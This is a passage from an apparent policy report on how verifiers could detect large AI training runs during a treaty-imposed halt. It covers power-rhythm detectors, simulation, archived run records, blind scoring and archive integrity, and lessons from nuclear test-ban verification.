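When the current of many chips is measured together, the fine detail is lost first. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the pattern of current in one chip with a probe. Across many chips, millisecond timing offsets would blur the fastest parts of that pattern, and a facility meter that takes ten readings a second could not record them anyway. Results from such a probe therefore apply to a large cluster only if the verifier puts probes on individual chips there too.

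Counters on each chip should give much the same readings in a large run as in a small one, apart from longer waits, but there will be many more readings. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of chips at any moment, a cluster of 10,000 chips produces about 100 false flags at a time. In a large training run, the detector would flag most of the chips together, so the verifier could choose to raise an alarm only when the flagged share is high. This works as long as false flags are scattered, but a software update that made every chip look suspicious at once would still trigger a false alarm.

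Gradient traffic grows with the cluster in a predictable way. In a common arrangement, the chips pass pieces of their gradients around a ring, and each chip sends

2 × (N − 1) / N

times the size of the full set of gradients in every step. The factor is 1.75 for eight chips and almost exactly 2 for 4,096. The traffic per chip therefore hardly changes, and the total grows roughly in proportion to N. But large models do not fit on one chip, so developers also divide the model itself, which adds other traffic and changes its timing. A test on eight chips that each hold a whole model would miss this.

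Energy accounts are harder to use for a whole building. Meta planned for cooling and other mechanical equipment to take about 300 kilowatts, a tenth of the 3 megawatts at each main switchboard, and in summer the demand sometimes exceeded the plan. This load also changes with the weather, so a verifier trying to account for all but 5 per cent of the energy would need to meter the computers separately from the cooling.

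Some evidence appears only at the largest scale. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* notes that when one training job runs in step across several sites, the power draw of every site follows the same timing. Ordinary inference would not easily explain power rhythms that speed up and slow down together at two distant sites. A test on a single cluster cannot show how reliably a verifier could detect this shared timing.

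### Power smoothing and batteries

Large, regular swings in power draw can damage generators and disturb the grid, so honest operators have good reason to remove them. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to do this. Software can give the chips filler work during the dips, firmware can keep each chip's draw above a set floor, and batteries or similar devices can absorb the swings.

With these measures in place, signal strength no longer depends simply on cluster size. Ardestani and colleagues ran a software smoother on a cluster the size of a whole site and report that it removed the training pulses completely while reducing performance by less than 3 per cent. A facility power meter might therefore show no rhythm from a very large training run even if the operator was not trying to hide it. This result is the strongest published evidence against relying on such a meter alone.

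The verifier's options depend on the equipment. For storage, Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, since it charges and discharges in the same rhythm as the chips' power draw. But if the storage is in the racks, which Choukse and colleagues consider the best place for it, a verifier would have to put meters inside the racks. Moving the meter does not help with filler work, because filler work makes the chips themselves draw steadier power.

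Filler work does show up in energy records as higher consumption. When Choukse and colleagues simulated firmware that kept power draw at or above 90 per cent of the chips' rated power, the job used 10.5 per cent more energy. A site that only serves models also has less need for smoothing, because the power draw of its independent jobs already averages out. A treaty could require operators to declare smoothing equipment and explain why they need it.

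Engineers can measure the effect of smoothing and wiring without training anything. Choukse and colleagues tested the GB200's firmware with an artificial load that switched between high and low power. Running the same kind of load on a full-size cluster would show how much of a known rhythm reaches the verifier's meter, but not whether real training keeps its rhythm at that size, because the engineers would have set the timing themselves.

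### A scaling test

Engineers could run the same kind of job on 8, 64, 512 and 4,096 chips to see how real training behaves as clusters grow. At each size they would measure the length of the cycle, the depth of the dip, how much the rhythm drifts and the detector's score, taking readings both at the chips and at the meter the verifier plans to use. Forty minutes of training on 4,096 H100s stays just under 10²² FLOP, so even the largest run would need no advance approval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

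The engineers must write down their prediction for each size before they measure it, because almost any result would look predictable if they fitted a curve after measuring everything. The prediction for 64 chips is based on one measured size and the arithmetic above. For 512 chips they can extrapolate from two measured sizes, and for 4,096 from three.

They also have to choose whether the model grows with the cluster. If it stays the same size, each chip gets less work per step and spends more of its time communicating. If the model and batch both grow, the cycle may change much less. Developers do some of each, so the test should cover both.

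Suppose the engineers test ten set-ups and make 30 predictions in all, each with a range that should contain the result nine times out of ten. About three predictions should then fail. If the ranges were right and the results independent, the chance of seven or more failures would be less than 3 per cent, so that many would mean the engineers had underestimated their errors. The chance of no failures would be 4 per cent, so having none might mean the ranges were too wide to be useful. Three failures at 4,096 chips, all with a weaker signal than predicted, would be more worrying than three spread across the sizes.

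A good result would show that the engineers can predict the signal when the cluster grows eightfold, for the set-ups and sizes they tested, but going from 4,096 to 100,000 chips is an increase of about 24-fold. Repeating the tests at the same sizes would make the curve more precise within that range but could not show whether it continues beyond it.

There are reasons to expect results to change abruptly as jobs grow. At Meta's site, 83,000 GPUs share 60 main switchboards in five buildings, or about 1,400 GPUs per switchboard and 17,000 per building. A job on 4,096 chips could spread over three switchboards without leaving a building. A larger job might cross into another building, use another layer of the network or need a different way of dividing the model among chips.

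The grid can also cause a break. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that allows swings of up to 10 megawatts. If each H100 adds 667 watts to the swing, as in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, 4,096 chips swing by 2.7 megawatts, which is within the limit. At about 15,000 chips, the operator would have to turn on smoothing and the rhythm could largely vanish, even though every prediction up to 4,096 chips might have been correct. The verifier can reduce this risk by listing what changes above the largest tested size and testing each change separately, but the list may be incomplete.

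### A simulated data centre

Simulation can model training runs larger than the law allows. Kimpson and colleagues used it to test whether a power meter at a facility's input could detect training. They took their model of power use during training from Ko and Zhu, who developed it to study grid stability.

Kimpson and colleagues set the length of step i at

T_i = 1 / (f₀ g_i (1 + ξ_i))

where f₀ is the run's basic rhythm in cycles a second. The random term ξ_i changes each step independently, typically by about 10 per cent. They added g_i, a slow drift around 1, to represent the lasting slowdowns of real runs. The power levels also vary slightly from step to step.

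No measurements from a modern AI data centre were public, so Ko and Zhu based their model's values on studies of GPUs and on reports from grid monitors that had linked AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle a second. Their model was also meant for grid planning, where a careful planner should overestimate the swings, whereas a careful verifier should underestimate them. However, the assumed drop of 30 per cent is at the low end of the published range.

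Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues made their own model of it. It has a constant average load, random fluctuations spread between 0.1 and 4 cycles a second, and short pulses when the AI model processes prompts. They deliberately gave it more power in the relevant frequency range than training has. They also treated all inference as one service, although the fluctuations of many independent copies would partly cancel out. Both choices make detection harder, but the assumption that the fluctuations have no steady rhythm makes it easier. If a real service had such a rhythm, the detector could misclassify it as training, however weak its fluctuations were.

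The simulation represents the facility's main job as a single power waveform with the wattage of one accelerator board. Using one board's wattage has little effect on the detection rates, since only relative sizes matter, but using a single waveform assumes, without testing, that thousands of chips stay in step.

In the standard tests, the simulated meter takes 20 readings a second and records the facility's power with a little added noise and no smoothing from the wiring or power supplies. Other tests add filters and use slower meters.

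### Following a drifting rhythm

The detector takes five minutes of readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates the power at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then scores each frequency by the logarithm of its power divided by the frame's median power. A frequency with median power scores zero, and one with more power scores higher.

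The detector next looks for the best path through the frames, with one frequency in each. If k_j is the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, and L_j(k_j) is its score, the path's total is

V = (1/36) × [ Σ L_j(k_j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

The second sum subtracts one point for every position the path moves between frames. A drifting training run leaves a bright line that the path can follow with small moves. Inference leaves scattered bright spots, and jumping between them loses more points than it gains. The detector finds the path with the highest V using the *Viterbi algorithm*, which gives the exact answer without trying every path. Sonar operators and astronomers searching for gravitational waves use the same approach to follow faint tones that drift in frequency.

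Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1 per cent of windows without the main training run exceeded it. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the detector found all the training windows if the training rhythm drifted moderately, and 96 per cent, its lowest rate, at the strongest drift they tried. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent with no drift but only 23 per cent when the rhythm typically drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

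A meter with two readings a second was enough if it averaged each reading over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues state the 96 per cent figure for two or more readings a second, but they measured it at 20 readings a second. Their separate test of slower meters gave nearly 100 per cent at two readings a second, but apparently without drift, so the slowest adequate meter still needs testing with the strongest drift. Many real meters also filter out fast changes before they take a reading. Such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

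The threshold produced false alarms in two of 200 simulated inference windows, a rate of 1 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent, even if the simulated inference were perfectly realistic.

The detector also seemed to work well with mixed jobs. It raised an alarm in every test that reduced the main run's share of the load, even when that share was only 20 per cent. However, the simulation gave the rest of the load to small background training runs, which have their own rhythms, so some of the alarms may have come from those legal runs.

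### Deliberate hiding and false alarms

Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector against eight ways of hiding, each at several strengths. It still found at least 95 per cent of windows in 43 of the 46 combinations.

With the strongest method, the verifier had caught 44 per cent of day-long runs after one hour, 75 per cent after six hours and 87 per cent after a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13 per cent, the evidence was not growing on average, so running the same test for longer would probably never have caught them.

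In a small experiment with real training, hiding this well meant the operator needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. Another method needed 267 per cent more, and in simulations the verifier always caught it within six hours. As with the disguises tested on single chips, needing 93 per cent more computation would probably not stop a government. The experiment used a model with only 30 million weights, and Kimpson and colleagues say they do not know whether the increase would be the same at frontier scale.

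False alarms could be a bigger problem. Kimpson and colleagues also tested three more elaborate classifiers on five loads that were not training, including an ordinary program with a regular cycle, inference requests that arrived in regular waves, and the oscillation of a chip's own power controller. Each classifier labelled at least 97 per cent of each load's recordings as training. An alarm from a power meter therefore means that something large is repeating regularly, and the verifier needs other evidence to identify it.

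Power controllers may be less of a problem in a large cluster. Controllers on separate chips would not normally oscillate in step, so Kimpson and colleagues expect their combined signal to grow only with √N, where N is the number of chips. As the cluster grows, that signal should become small compared with the rhythm of training. Regular waves of requests would not shrink in the same way if they reached all the servers together.

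Kimpson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is its reliance on synthetic traces. They plan to repeat the work with several GPUs and an external meter but do not yet have the equipment.

### Checking a simulator against real facilities

A simulator is trustworthy when it predicts measurements that its makers did not use to build it. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) applies this test to a simulator of the power draw of inference servers. The researchers trained its generator on recordings of seven models on two generations of GPU, and kept 15 per cent of the recordings for testing. They compared the simulated and recorded power on energy use, the spread of power levels and autocorrelation. Autocorrelation matters most to a verifier because it reveals false or missing rhythms. The check for a whole site relied on a single day of activity records from a coding service.

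*A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) tests its model at more levels. It compares the model with individual training servers, a rack of several servers (for changes within seconds) and a whole facility (for average power, variation and autocorrelation). The paper did not adjust the power levels to fit, but it chose the length of the training cycle from the range seen in other racks, so a match in frequency is weaker evidence than a match in power levels.

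A facility power detector needs several readings a second from a whole site whose workloads are known, which neither check covers. A model can correctly predict a building's average load for each minute and still get the changes within each second wrong. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the place of measurement also matters, because a meter at the grid connection may give identical readings when the computers reduce their work and when they switch to backup power.

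More data became public in 2025 and 2026, but most of it comes from chips or servers. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides labelled power recordings from GPUs during fine-tuning and inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) provides H100 power readings taken every tenth of a second and uses simulation to scale them up to a whole facility. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) still describes the limited use of field measurements from data centres as the main gap in the research.

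Facility data may not be useful to a verifier, as Meta's site shows. Its rack sensors average the power over one second, and the monitoring system stores a value every few seconds. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, one-second averaging alone cut detection to 32 per cent. Ardestani and colleagues connected an oscilloscope to a rack and checked panels that supply several racks, and found that the sensors also consistently overestimated the power. A verifier who calibrated a simulator with these stored readings would copy the sensors' errors and have almost no record of the rhythm of the power draw.

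The most useful check would be to run the detector on both simulated and real data from the same site. Engineers would simulate the site running permitted workloads, record the same workloads there with the verifier's meter, and compare the detector's scores. If 5 per cent of the real windows exceeded a threshold that only 1 per cent should exceed, the simulated background would be too inaccurate to predict the detector's false-alarm rate. This check is possible during a halt, but checking the simulated training signal would still require archived recordings or short runs on full clusters.

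### Network simulators and replayed traffic

A network simulator can help engineers find out why a training rhythm changes with scale. It starts with the computations and messages in one training step, then calculates when each can begin from chip speed and link capacity. Engineers can add another layer of switches or slow down one chip and see how the step changes. The power model that Kimpson and colleagues used cannot show these effects because its makers set the cycle length directly.

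Meta used an internal simulator of this general kind to predict training performance before its new chips arrived. Partly based on those predictions, its engineers planned for a limit of 960 watts per GPU, then raised it to 1,020 watts after measuring the finished cluster. The first figure was deliberately cautious, but even an operator with full knowledge of its own site had to correct its plan.

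A verifier would need to combine such a simulator with a model of each chip's power, since the messages sent between chips do not determine how much electricity the chips use while they wait. Small errors in waiting time and power level can then add up, because the first may shift the simulated rhythm and the second may make it look stronger than it is.

Engineers can test the real network by replaying recorded traffic. They log the size, timing and destination of the messages in a small permitted run, then send random data in the same pattern. The cables, switches and traffic meters carry a realistic load, but no model is trained. Even on the largest clusters, this can show whether a network tap loses data at full speed or a traffic limit lets through some messages it should block.

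Replay is less reliable as evidence about timing. In real training, a delayed message delays the next computation, which changes when later messages leave. A replay that sends each message at its original time ignores these delays, so it produces the wrong traffic pattern when the network is congested. A better replay makes each message wait for the ones it depends on. But to imitate 50,000 chips from a recording of 500, engineers must also invent the messages of the other 49,500, and they can only check those messages against runs of a size that someone has recorded.

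## Using records of past training runs

Once a halt begins, the runs completed before it are the only real examples of very large training jobs that lasted for weeks. A verifier could test a detector on recordings of those runs, much as seismologists can use old recordings of nuclear explosions. But hardly anyone has published the signals a detector needs. Developers have described runs on more than 10,000 chips without giving power readings, and the public readings taken often enough for a detector come from much smaller jobs.

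### Accounts of large runs

Meta published an early detailed training log for its model OPT-175B in 2022. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that the log documents over 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 A100 GPUs. Such a log shows how often a large run breaks down, but it contains no power data for testing a power detector.

*MegaScale* (2024) describes a much larger ByteDance training run, which used more than 10,000 GPUs for several weeks and restarted over 100 times. The engineers monitored network traffic down to the millisecond and stored the timing of every step in a database. Because each step should produce similar traffic to the one before, they also used irregularities in the traffic to find faults. A verifier would want almost exactly these records, but for this run ByteDance published only a graph of the model's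 falling error, with the scale removed.

Two later projects were smaller but more open. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a model with 65 billion weights trained on 480 GPUs. Its developers saved 360 *checkpoints*, copies of the model from which a run can restart. Hardware failed almost every week. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs. Lablup collected 751 kinds of reading every 30 seconds for 55 days. One storage fault delayed the start of training on 60 servers by more than eight hours, although it had not appeared in tests on two to four servers.

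### Datasets from clusters

The Shanghai AI Laboratory released records of about 880,000 jobs from six months of 2023. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that pretraining made up 3.2 per cent of jobs on one of the laboratory's two clusters but used 94 per cent of the GPU time. A test that picked jobs at random would therefore include few large-scale training jobs. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* lists this dataset among several that give no detailed information about power use.

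MIT's 2021 Supercloud dataset includes each GPU's power, measured ten times a second. The cluster's users ran all kinds of jobs, which were not set up as labelled tests of language models. Newer datasets have better labels but cover fewer chips. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies measured training and inference on up to 16 servers for *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) comes with power, temperature and network readings from 32 H200s.

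| Record | Published | Chips | What was recorded | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 2022 | 992 A100s | Interruptions | As they happened |
| ByteDance production run | 2024 | Over 10,000 | Network traffic, step timings (both unpublished) | Down to milliseconds |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 16,384 H100s | Interruptions and their causes | As they happened |
| K2 | 2025 | 480 | Checkpoints, hardware failures | 360 checkpoints |
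| Solar Open | 2026 | 504 B200s | GPU, network, storage and system readings | Every 30 seconds |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2024 | 4,704 A100s | Jobs | Per job |
| MIT Supercloud | 2021 | Mixed jobs | Power of each GPU | 10 a second |
| National Laboratory of the Rockies | 2026 | Up to 64 H100s | Power | 10 a second |

Cloud companies have measured power at larger scale but released little of the data. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* describes a study in which Patel and colleagues metered GPUs, servers and whole rows in cloud data centres. Training peaks came within about 3 per cent of the power limit because the chips peaked together, while inference left about 21 per cent unused. The production trace from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA covers only a few minutes and gives power on a relative scale. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting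 AI Workloads* (2026) also prints a real training trace and notes the general lack of such data.

The best unpublished records may belong to electricity companies. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) notes that the synchronised steps in power inside a data centre also reach substations and the grid connection. Data from grid monitors has linked AI sites to oscillations near one cycle a second, so some monitors must take more than two readings a second. An electricity company also has less reason than the data centre's operator to disguise what its meters recorded. But it does not know which jobs were running, so someone else has to label the records.

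### What slow records can test

Lablup's readings are far too infrequent to show individual training steps, but they show checkpoints. During the main part of the run, the GPUs were more than 99 per cent busy except for a brief dip about every 2 hours 13 minutes, when the cluster saved the model. Each dip coincided with a burst of writing to storage. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, power during a checkpoint fell nearly to the level of a GPU that is switched on but doing little work, while power during continuous inference never fell that far. A detector could look for these dips even in an archive with only two readings a minute.

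A tool that looks for regular saves of the model would need to allow the interval between saves to change. At Lablup's site, the interval rose to 3 hours 19 minutes when the developers began training on longer texts, then fell to 1 hour 22 minutes when they lengthened the texts again. The dips during saves can also be very short. ByteDance's software copies the model to ordinary memory within several seconds, then lets training continue while it writes the copy to storage. An operator who wanted to hide training could save at irregular times with little downside, so this method would mainly catch careless operators.

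### The Llama 3 run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the most detailed public account of a run far above the proposed ceiling. It covers 54 days of training the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Meta counted 466 interruptions (47 planned and 419 unplanned), or one every 2 hours 47 minutes on average. The cluster still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, so the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes.

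The totals are consistent, but some details are not. According to the paper, maintenance interrupted training at least once a day, which would mean at least 54 interruptions rather than 47. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* repeats Meta's figure of 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs, or 30.1 per cent of the unexpected ones, but 148 out of 419 is 35 per cent. These errors hardly affect a verifier, but they show why an archive needs the original log as well as the summary.

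Meta describes sudden power swings "on the order of tens of megawatts" when tens of thousands of GPUs start or stop together. If all 16,384 H100s went from full power to idle, a drop of 667 watts each, the swing would be about 11 megawatts, not counting the rest of the equipment. Meta's larger figure may include that equipment or describe bigger groups of chips. Either way, it does not measure the swing in each training step, and Meta published no power readings over time that would show it.

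The account can still test some assumptions behind a detector. If interruptions came at random, the chance of 12 hours without one would be

e^(−12 × 466 / 1,296) ≈ 1.3 per cent

where 1,296 is the number of hours in 54 days. A detector that needed half a day of unbroken rhythm would therefore almost never get it. The five-minute windows used by Kimpson and colleagues should cope much better, because a typical gap would spoil only a few of them. Meta also saw the speed of training vary by 1 to 2 per cent between day and night. That would move a rhythm of one cycle a second by at most 0.02 cycles, which is less than the spacing between the frequencies their detector checks.

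The length of a training step is a bigger problem for this detector. For most of the run, Meta used 16 million tokens in each step. By the rule of six FLOP per weight for each token, one step takes

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 16 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A Llama 3 training step would take about 2.4 seconds on 16,384 H100s running at full rated speed. It would take a little over four seconds at 55 per cent of rated speed, which ByteDance's software reached on 12,288 chips. That is longer than the slowest rhythm Kimpson and colleagues search for, which repeats every 3.3 seconds.

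ByteDance's measured times also suggest that training steps can be too slow for the detector's search range. With its software, a step for a model with 175 billion weights took between 6.3 and 32 seconds in all eight set-ups, which used from 256 to 12,288 chips. The detector might still catch such a run, because a sharp-edged wave also contains weaker rhythms at two, three or more times its basic rate, and some of those fall within the range. There may also be faster cycles within a step that it could detect. But the simulated tests used training rhythms inside the range, so their detection rates do not cover these cases. The developers could widen the range, but they would then have to measure the false-alarm rate again.

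The Llama 3 account contains no signal to feed into a detector, so it cannot provide a detection rate. Even a complete power recording would provide only one independent run, although 54 days on this cluster at 55 per cent of rated speed amount to more than 35 times the ceiling.

### Scoring a detector blind

If better recordings become available, the developers must not be able to adjust the detector to fit the test labels. They first freeze the detector by fixing its code, the window length, the rule for combining windows and the rule for setting the threshold, and they leave a copy with a *custodian*. The custodian is a third party that neither built the detector nor supplied the recordings, and only the custodian holds the labels.

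The custodian prepares whole training runs, including their restarts, and matches each with an equally long period of inference on the same type of chip, with the same kind of meter and a similar average load, preferably from the same season. Otherwise the detector might score well by picking up differences between buildings or in summer cooling. Kimpson and colleagues expect a verifier to set the threshold from readings taken at the site when no training is running, so the custodian must also supply some of these readings and keep them out of the scored set.

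The detector then gives one verdict for each recording and the time of any alarm. The custodian reveals the labels only after receiving all the verdicts. If the developers fix the detector afterwards, the next test needs new recordings. Kimpson's trial of Gargiulo and Kulp's method was fairly close to this procedure, but he made the recordings himself and knew the labels.

Results should be reported separately for each generation of hardware, since an average could hide a failure on the newest chips. This leaves few runs for each generation. At most about 99 runs above 10²⁴ FLOP existed by mid-2025. If developers supplied usable recordings of 99 runs, divided equally among three generations, a perfect score on the 33 runs in each would show a detection rate of at least 91 per cent for that generation, at 95 per cent confidence. A perfect score on six runs would show a rate of at least 61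 per cent. More models have passed 10²⁴ FLOP since then, but their runs will help little unless somebody recorded their power use.

Measuring a detector's false alarm rate also requires long recordings. A detector that raises no alarm in 54 days of inference could still raise about 20 a year. Public request logs can help because engineers can replay them on a metered cluster during a halt. One from Microsoft's Azure service covers more than 44 million requests over nine days, and another, BurstGPT, covers more than 10 million over 213 days. These logs make the timing of the load realistic, but the engineers must still choose the chips and serving software.

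### Sensors, disguises and age

No independent verifier is known to have had a sensor in place during these runs, so an archive contains only what the operator's equipment saved. A verifier could put a new meter beside the old sensors during permitted work and learn how their readings differ. At the Meta site that Ardestani and colleagues describe, this comparison would let the verifier correct the rack sensors' overestimates, but not recover a periodic pattern that their one-second averaging had removed.

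The archived records also come from operators who were not trying to hide anything. Engineers can partly make up for this by adding a recording of inference to a recording of training. The result is realistic when the two jobs use separate chips behind one meter, because their power adds up, but much less so when they share a chip, because each job then changes the other's timing. Engineers can also stretch or shift the steps in a recording, but they cannot be sure that real chips and power supplies would respond in the same way.

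Recordings become less useful as equipment and training methods change. Meta trained OPT-175B on A100s, and ByteDance's run used chips from the same generation. Recordings of such runs would not cover training methods developed since, or show whether a detector works behind the rack power supply proposed in *EasyRider*, which turns a sudden 80 per cent fall in the rack's power into a gradual change over tens of seconds.

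Published accounts also leave out many failed runs, because developers mostly write about models they finished. A run that crashes after a day may have an irregular rhythm, but it could already have passed the ceiling. Lablup recorded 224 multi-server training sessions in 73 days, and the Shanghai laboratory found that many jobs failed soon after starting. The custodian should therefore choose runs at random from a complete list of large jobs instead of accepting the developer's selection. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that cloud providers already hold billing information and basic data on how customers use their hardware. It suggests that providers could probably use this information to develop ways of classifying jobs and counting their computation. These records could supply the list for rented clusters, but if a company owns its data centre, it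 may hold the only list.

### Whether an archive is genuine

A government or company that plans to cheat could alter the recordings it supplies. It might remove runs that resemble its secret method, label some training as inference, or exaggerate the rhythm of training so that developers build a detector that misses weaker rhythms. Blind scoring would not reveal any of this, because the custodian would use the same false recordings or labels.

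A *cryptographic hash* is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If an operator gives a third party the hash of each day's readings at the end of that day, it cannot later alter those readings without detection. The hash does not show that the original readings were true, and it cannot protect old files whose hashes nobody deposited.

Comparing independent records is a better check on old data. Each of the 466 interruptions to Llama 3's training should have left a drop in the cluster's power at the time given in the job log. Network traffic should have fallen at the same time, and storage traffic should have risen when the run reloaded its last checkpoint. The electricity company's meter should also show the larger drops. A forger would have to make all these records agree, including those kept by other companies. A state that controls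 its electricity company could still do this, so a rival government might reasonably trust only recordings from sites that its own experts had visited.

### What to record before a halt

Meters installed after a halt begins will never record a banned run from start to finish, so the most useful preparation is to put verifier-owned meters on several large clusters while such runs are still legal. The clusters should cover every current generation of chip and include at least one site with power smoothing, with meters on both sides of the smoothing equipment. The recorded runs should include reinforcement learning and training spread over several sites.

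An archive should hold far more than the two readings a second that Kimpson and colleagues found sufficient, since later detectors may use details that current ones don't. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* notes that power can also fluctuate 5 to 30 times a second within the high-power part of a cycle. Capturing the fastest of these fluctuations takes more than 60 readings a second. At 100 readings a second and four bytes each, one meter would produce about 1.9 gigabytes in 54 days, which is small enough to store without averaging. A fast probe on a single chip, taking 200,000 readings a second, would produce about 3.7 terabytes in the same time, so engineers would have to limit those probes to a sample of chips or to short periods.

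The readings need accurate clocks and a detailed job log. The log should give the number of chips in use, every start, stop and checkpoint, and every change that affects the length of a step. Meta doubled the number of tokens per step twice during the Llama 3 run, and without that information a tester could mistake a planned change in step length for an unexplained failure. The meters should also record several weeks of inference on the same cluster, before or after the training run, to provide the matched recordings.

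Developers could also test ways of disguising training during their last legal runs. For an hour at a time, they might insert pauses, vary the work in each step, or turn power smoothing on and off. An hour is less than a thousandth of a 54-day run, and the records would give verifiers an example of deliberate hiding on thousands of chips, which no existing archive is known to contain. Developers would use only disguises they were willing to reveal, so the records would not cover a state's secret methods.

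These recordings would contain trade secrets. Anyone who knows the length of a training step, the number of chips and their efficiency can estimate how much computation each step used, which gives some indication of the model's size. The custodian could keep the raw readings on an isolated computer, run the frozen detector there and release only one verdict per recording. Inspectors would have to read the detector's code first, because it could be written to encode secrets in the verdicts or alarm times. Relative power readings would hide the size of the cluster and still work for a detector that looks only for repeating patterns, but accounting for energy use requires the actual values.

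Heim and colleagues distinguish such basic information from a customer's code and training data, which cloud providers would need to check more detailed claims about a run. Most of the archive needs neither the code nor the training data. Its job labels can be as simple as "pretraining" or "inference", so developers could provide useful recordings without handing over the model. They would still have to trust the custodian with the timing of their runs.

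## How nuclear test-ban monitoring was validated without nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its supporters had to show that monitors could detect a secret test just as the tests they might have practised on were ending. The treaty has never entered into force, but the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to verify it, already runs a worldwide network of sensors. Test-ban monitoring is the closest precedent for validating AI workload detectors during a halt.

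### Measuring the size of an explosion

Much of the early work was for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a less ambitious agreement than a full ban, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1974. It limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Like a ceiling on the size of AI training runs, it allowed anything below the limit, so monitors had to estimate an explosion's size as well as detect it.

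Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how seismologists do this from thousands of kilometres away. They measure the largest swing, A_max, in the first waves to arrive and the duration T of one cycle, and calculate a magnitude

m = log(A_max / T) + C

where C corrects for distance. They average this over many stations and work out the explosion's energy, or *yield*, q, from

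m = a + b log q + bias correction

where a and b come from past explosions of known yield. The bias correction allows for the rock under each test site.

This correction caused most of the trouble. The United States had based its formula on its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. When seismologists applied the formula to Longshot, a 1965 American test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons, but the true yield was 80. If b is 0.75, a magnitude error of only 0.43 is enough to cause this overestimate, because 10^(0.43/0.75) is about 3.75. Without a correction, Soviet tests in Kazakhstan would also have looked too large.

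Archived recordings helped reduce the random error in yield estimates. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) estimated yields from recordings of 96 presumed explosions at the Soviet Shagan River site between 1965 and 1988. But researchers cannot measure the bias at a site from an archive unless they know the true yield of at least one explosion there. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of such data after ratification, but ratification stalled and the exchange did not happen until June 1988.

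The Joint Verification Experiment then let each government measure an explosion at the other's site. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to help resolve the verification dispute that was holding up ratification. The meeting produced a plan for two nuclear explosions that both sides would measure from close by. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

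The American method, CORRTEX, uses a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses show how much is left. The speed of the crushing gives the yield. An explosion measured this way also helps calibrate the seismic formula for that site. Estimates from the 1980s put the uncertainty of distant measurements of Soviet tests at a factor of up to 1.6 without calibration and 1.3 with it. For an estimate of 150 kilotons, calibration would narrow the range from 94–240 kilotons to 115–195.

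On the day of the second explosion, the US government said the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness (Reagan Library, 1988). The government already preferred this method and could hardly have finished a full comparison of the results by then.

Van der Vink and Paine report that a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons after the best available correction, but the excess was within random error. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in 1990. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle had been American administrations that wanted to keep testing, and that opponents of a ban had misrepresented the uncertainty in seismic measurements. Paine worked for an advocacy group, so their account is not neutral. Still, a government that dislikes a halt on AI training could similarly demand more accuracy than any detector can provide.

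### Telling a nuclear explosion from everything else

Under a complete ban, monitors must also determine whether an explosion was nuclear. The Department of Energy's *The Non-Proliferation Experiment* (1994) reports that American industry set off about 30 explosions of more than 50 tons on a typical working day, and a few each year of more than a kiloton. A state might use such a blast to hide a nuclear test, or claim that the test was an industrial explosion.

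In the Non-Proliferation Experiment on 22 September 1993, the US Department of Energy exploded 1.29 million kilograms of a commercial blasting agent 390 metres underground in Nevada, releasing about one kiloton of energy. The site was within 500 metres of several earlier nuclear explosions of comparable energy, so the waves passed through nearly the same rock and researchers could record them at many of the same places. Any large difference between the chemical and nuclear signals would therefore have come from the explosions. More than 60 stations on the mesa above and about 400 portable stations across the western United States recorded the blast.

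Distant stations recorded nearly the same signal from the chemical explosion as from a nuclear one, but the signal was stronger for the energy released. Formulas based on nuclear tests gave yields of 1.5 to 2.3 kilotons, up to about twice the actual energy. A monitor cannot use this difference to tell the two apart without other information about the yield. *Regional seismic observations of the Non-Proliferation Experiment at the Livermore NTS Network* concludes that seismic signals may not be enough to identify a contained chemical explosion as non-nuclear if the whole charge goes off at once.

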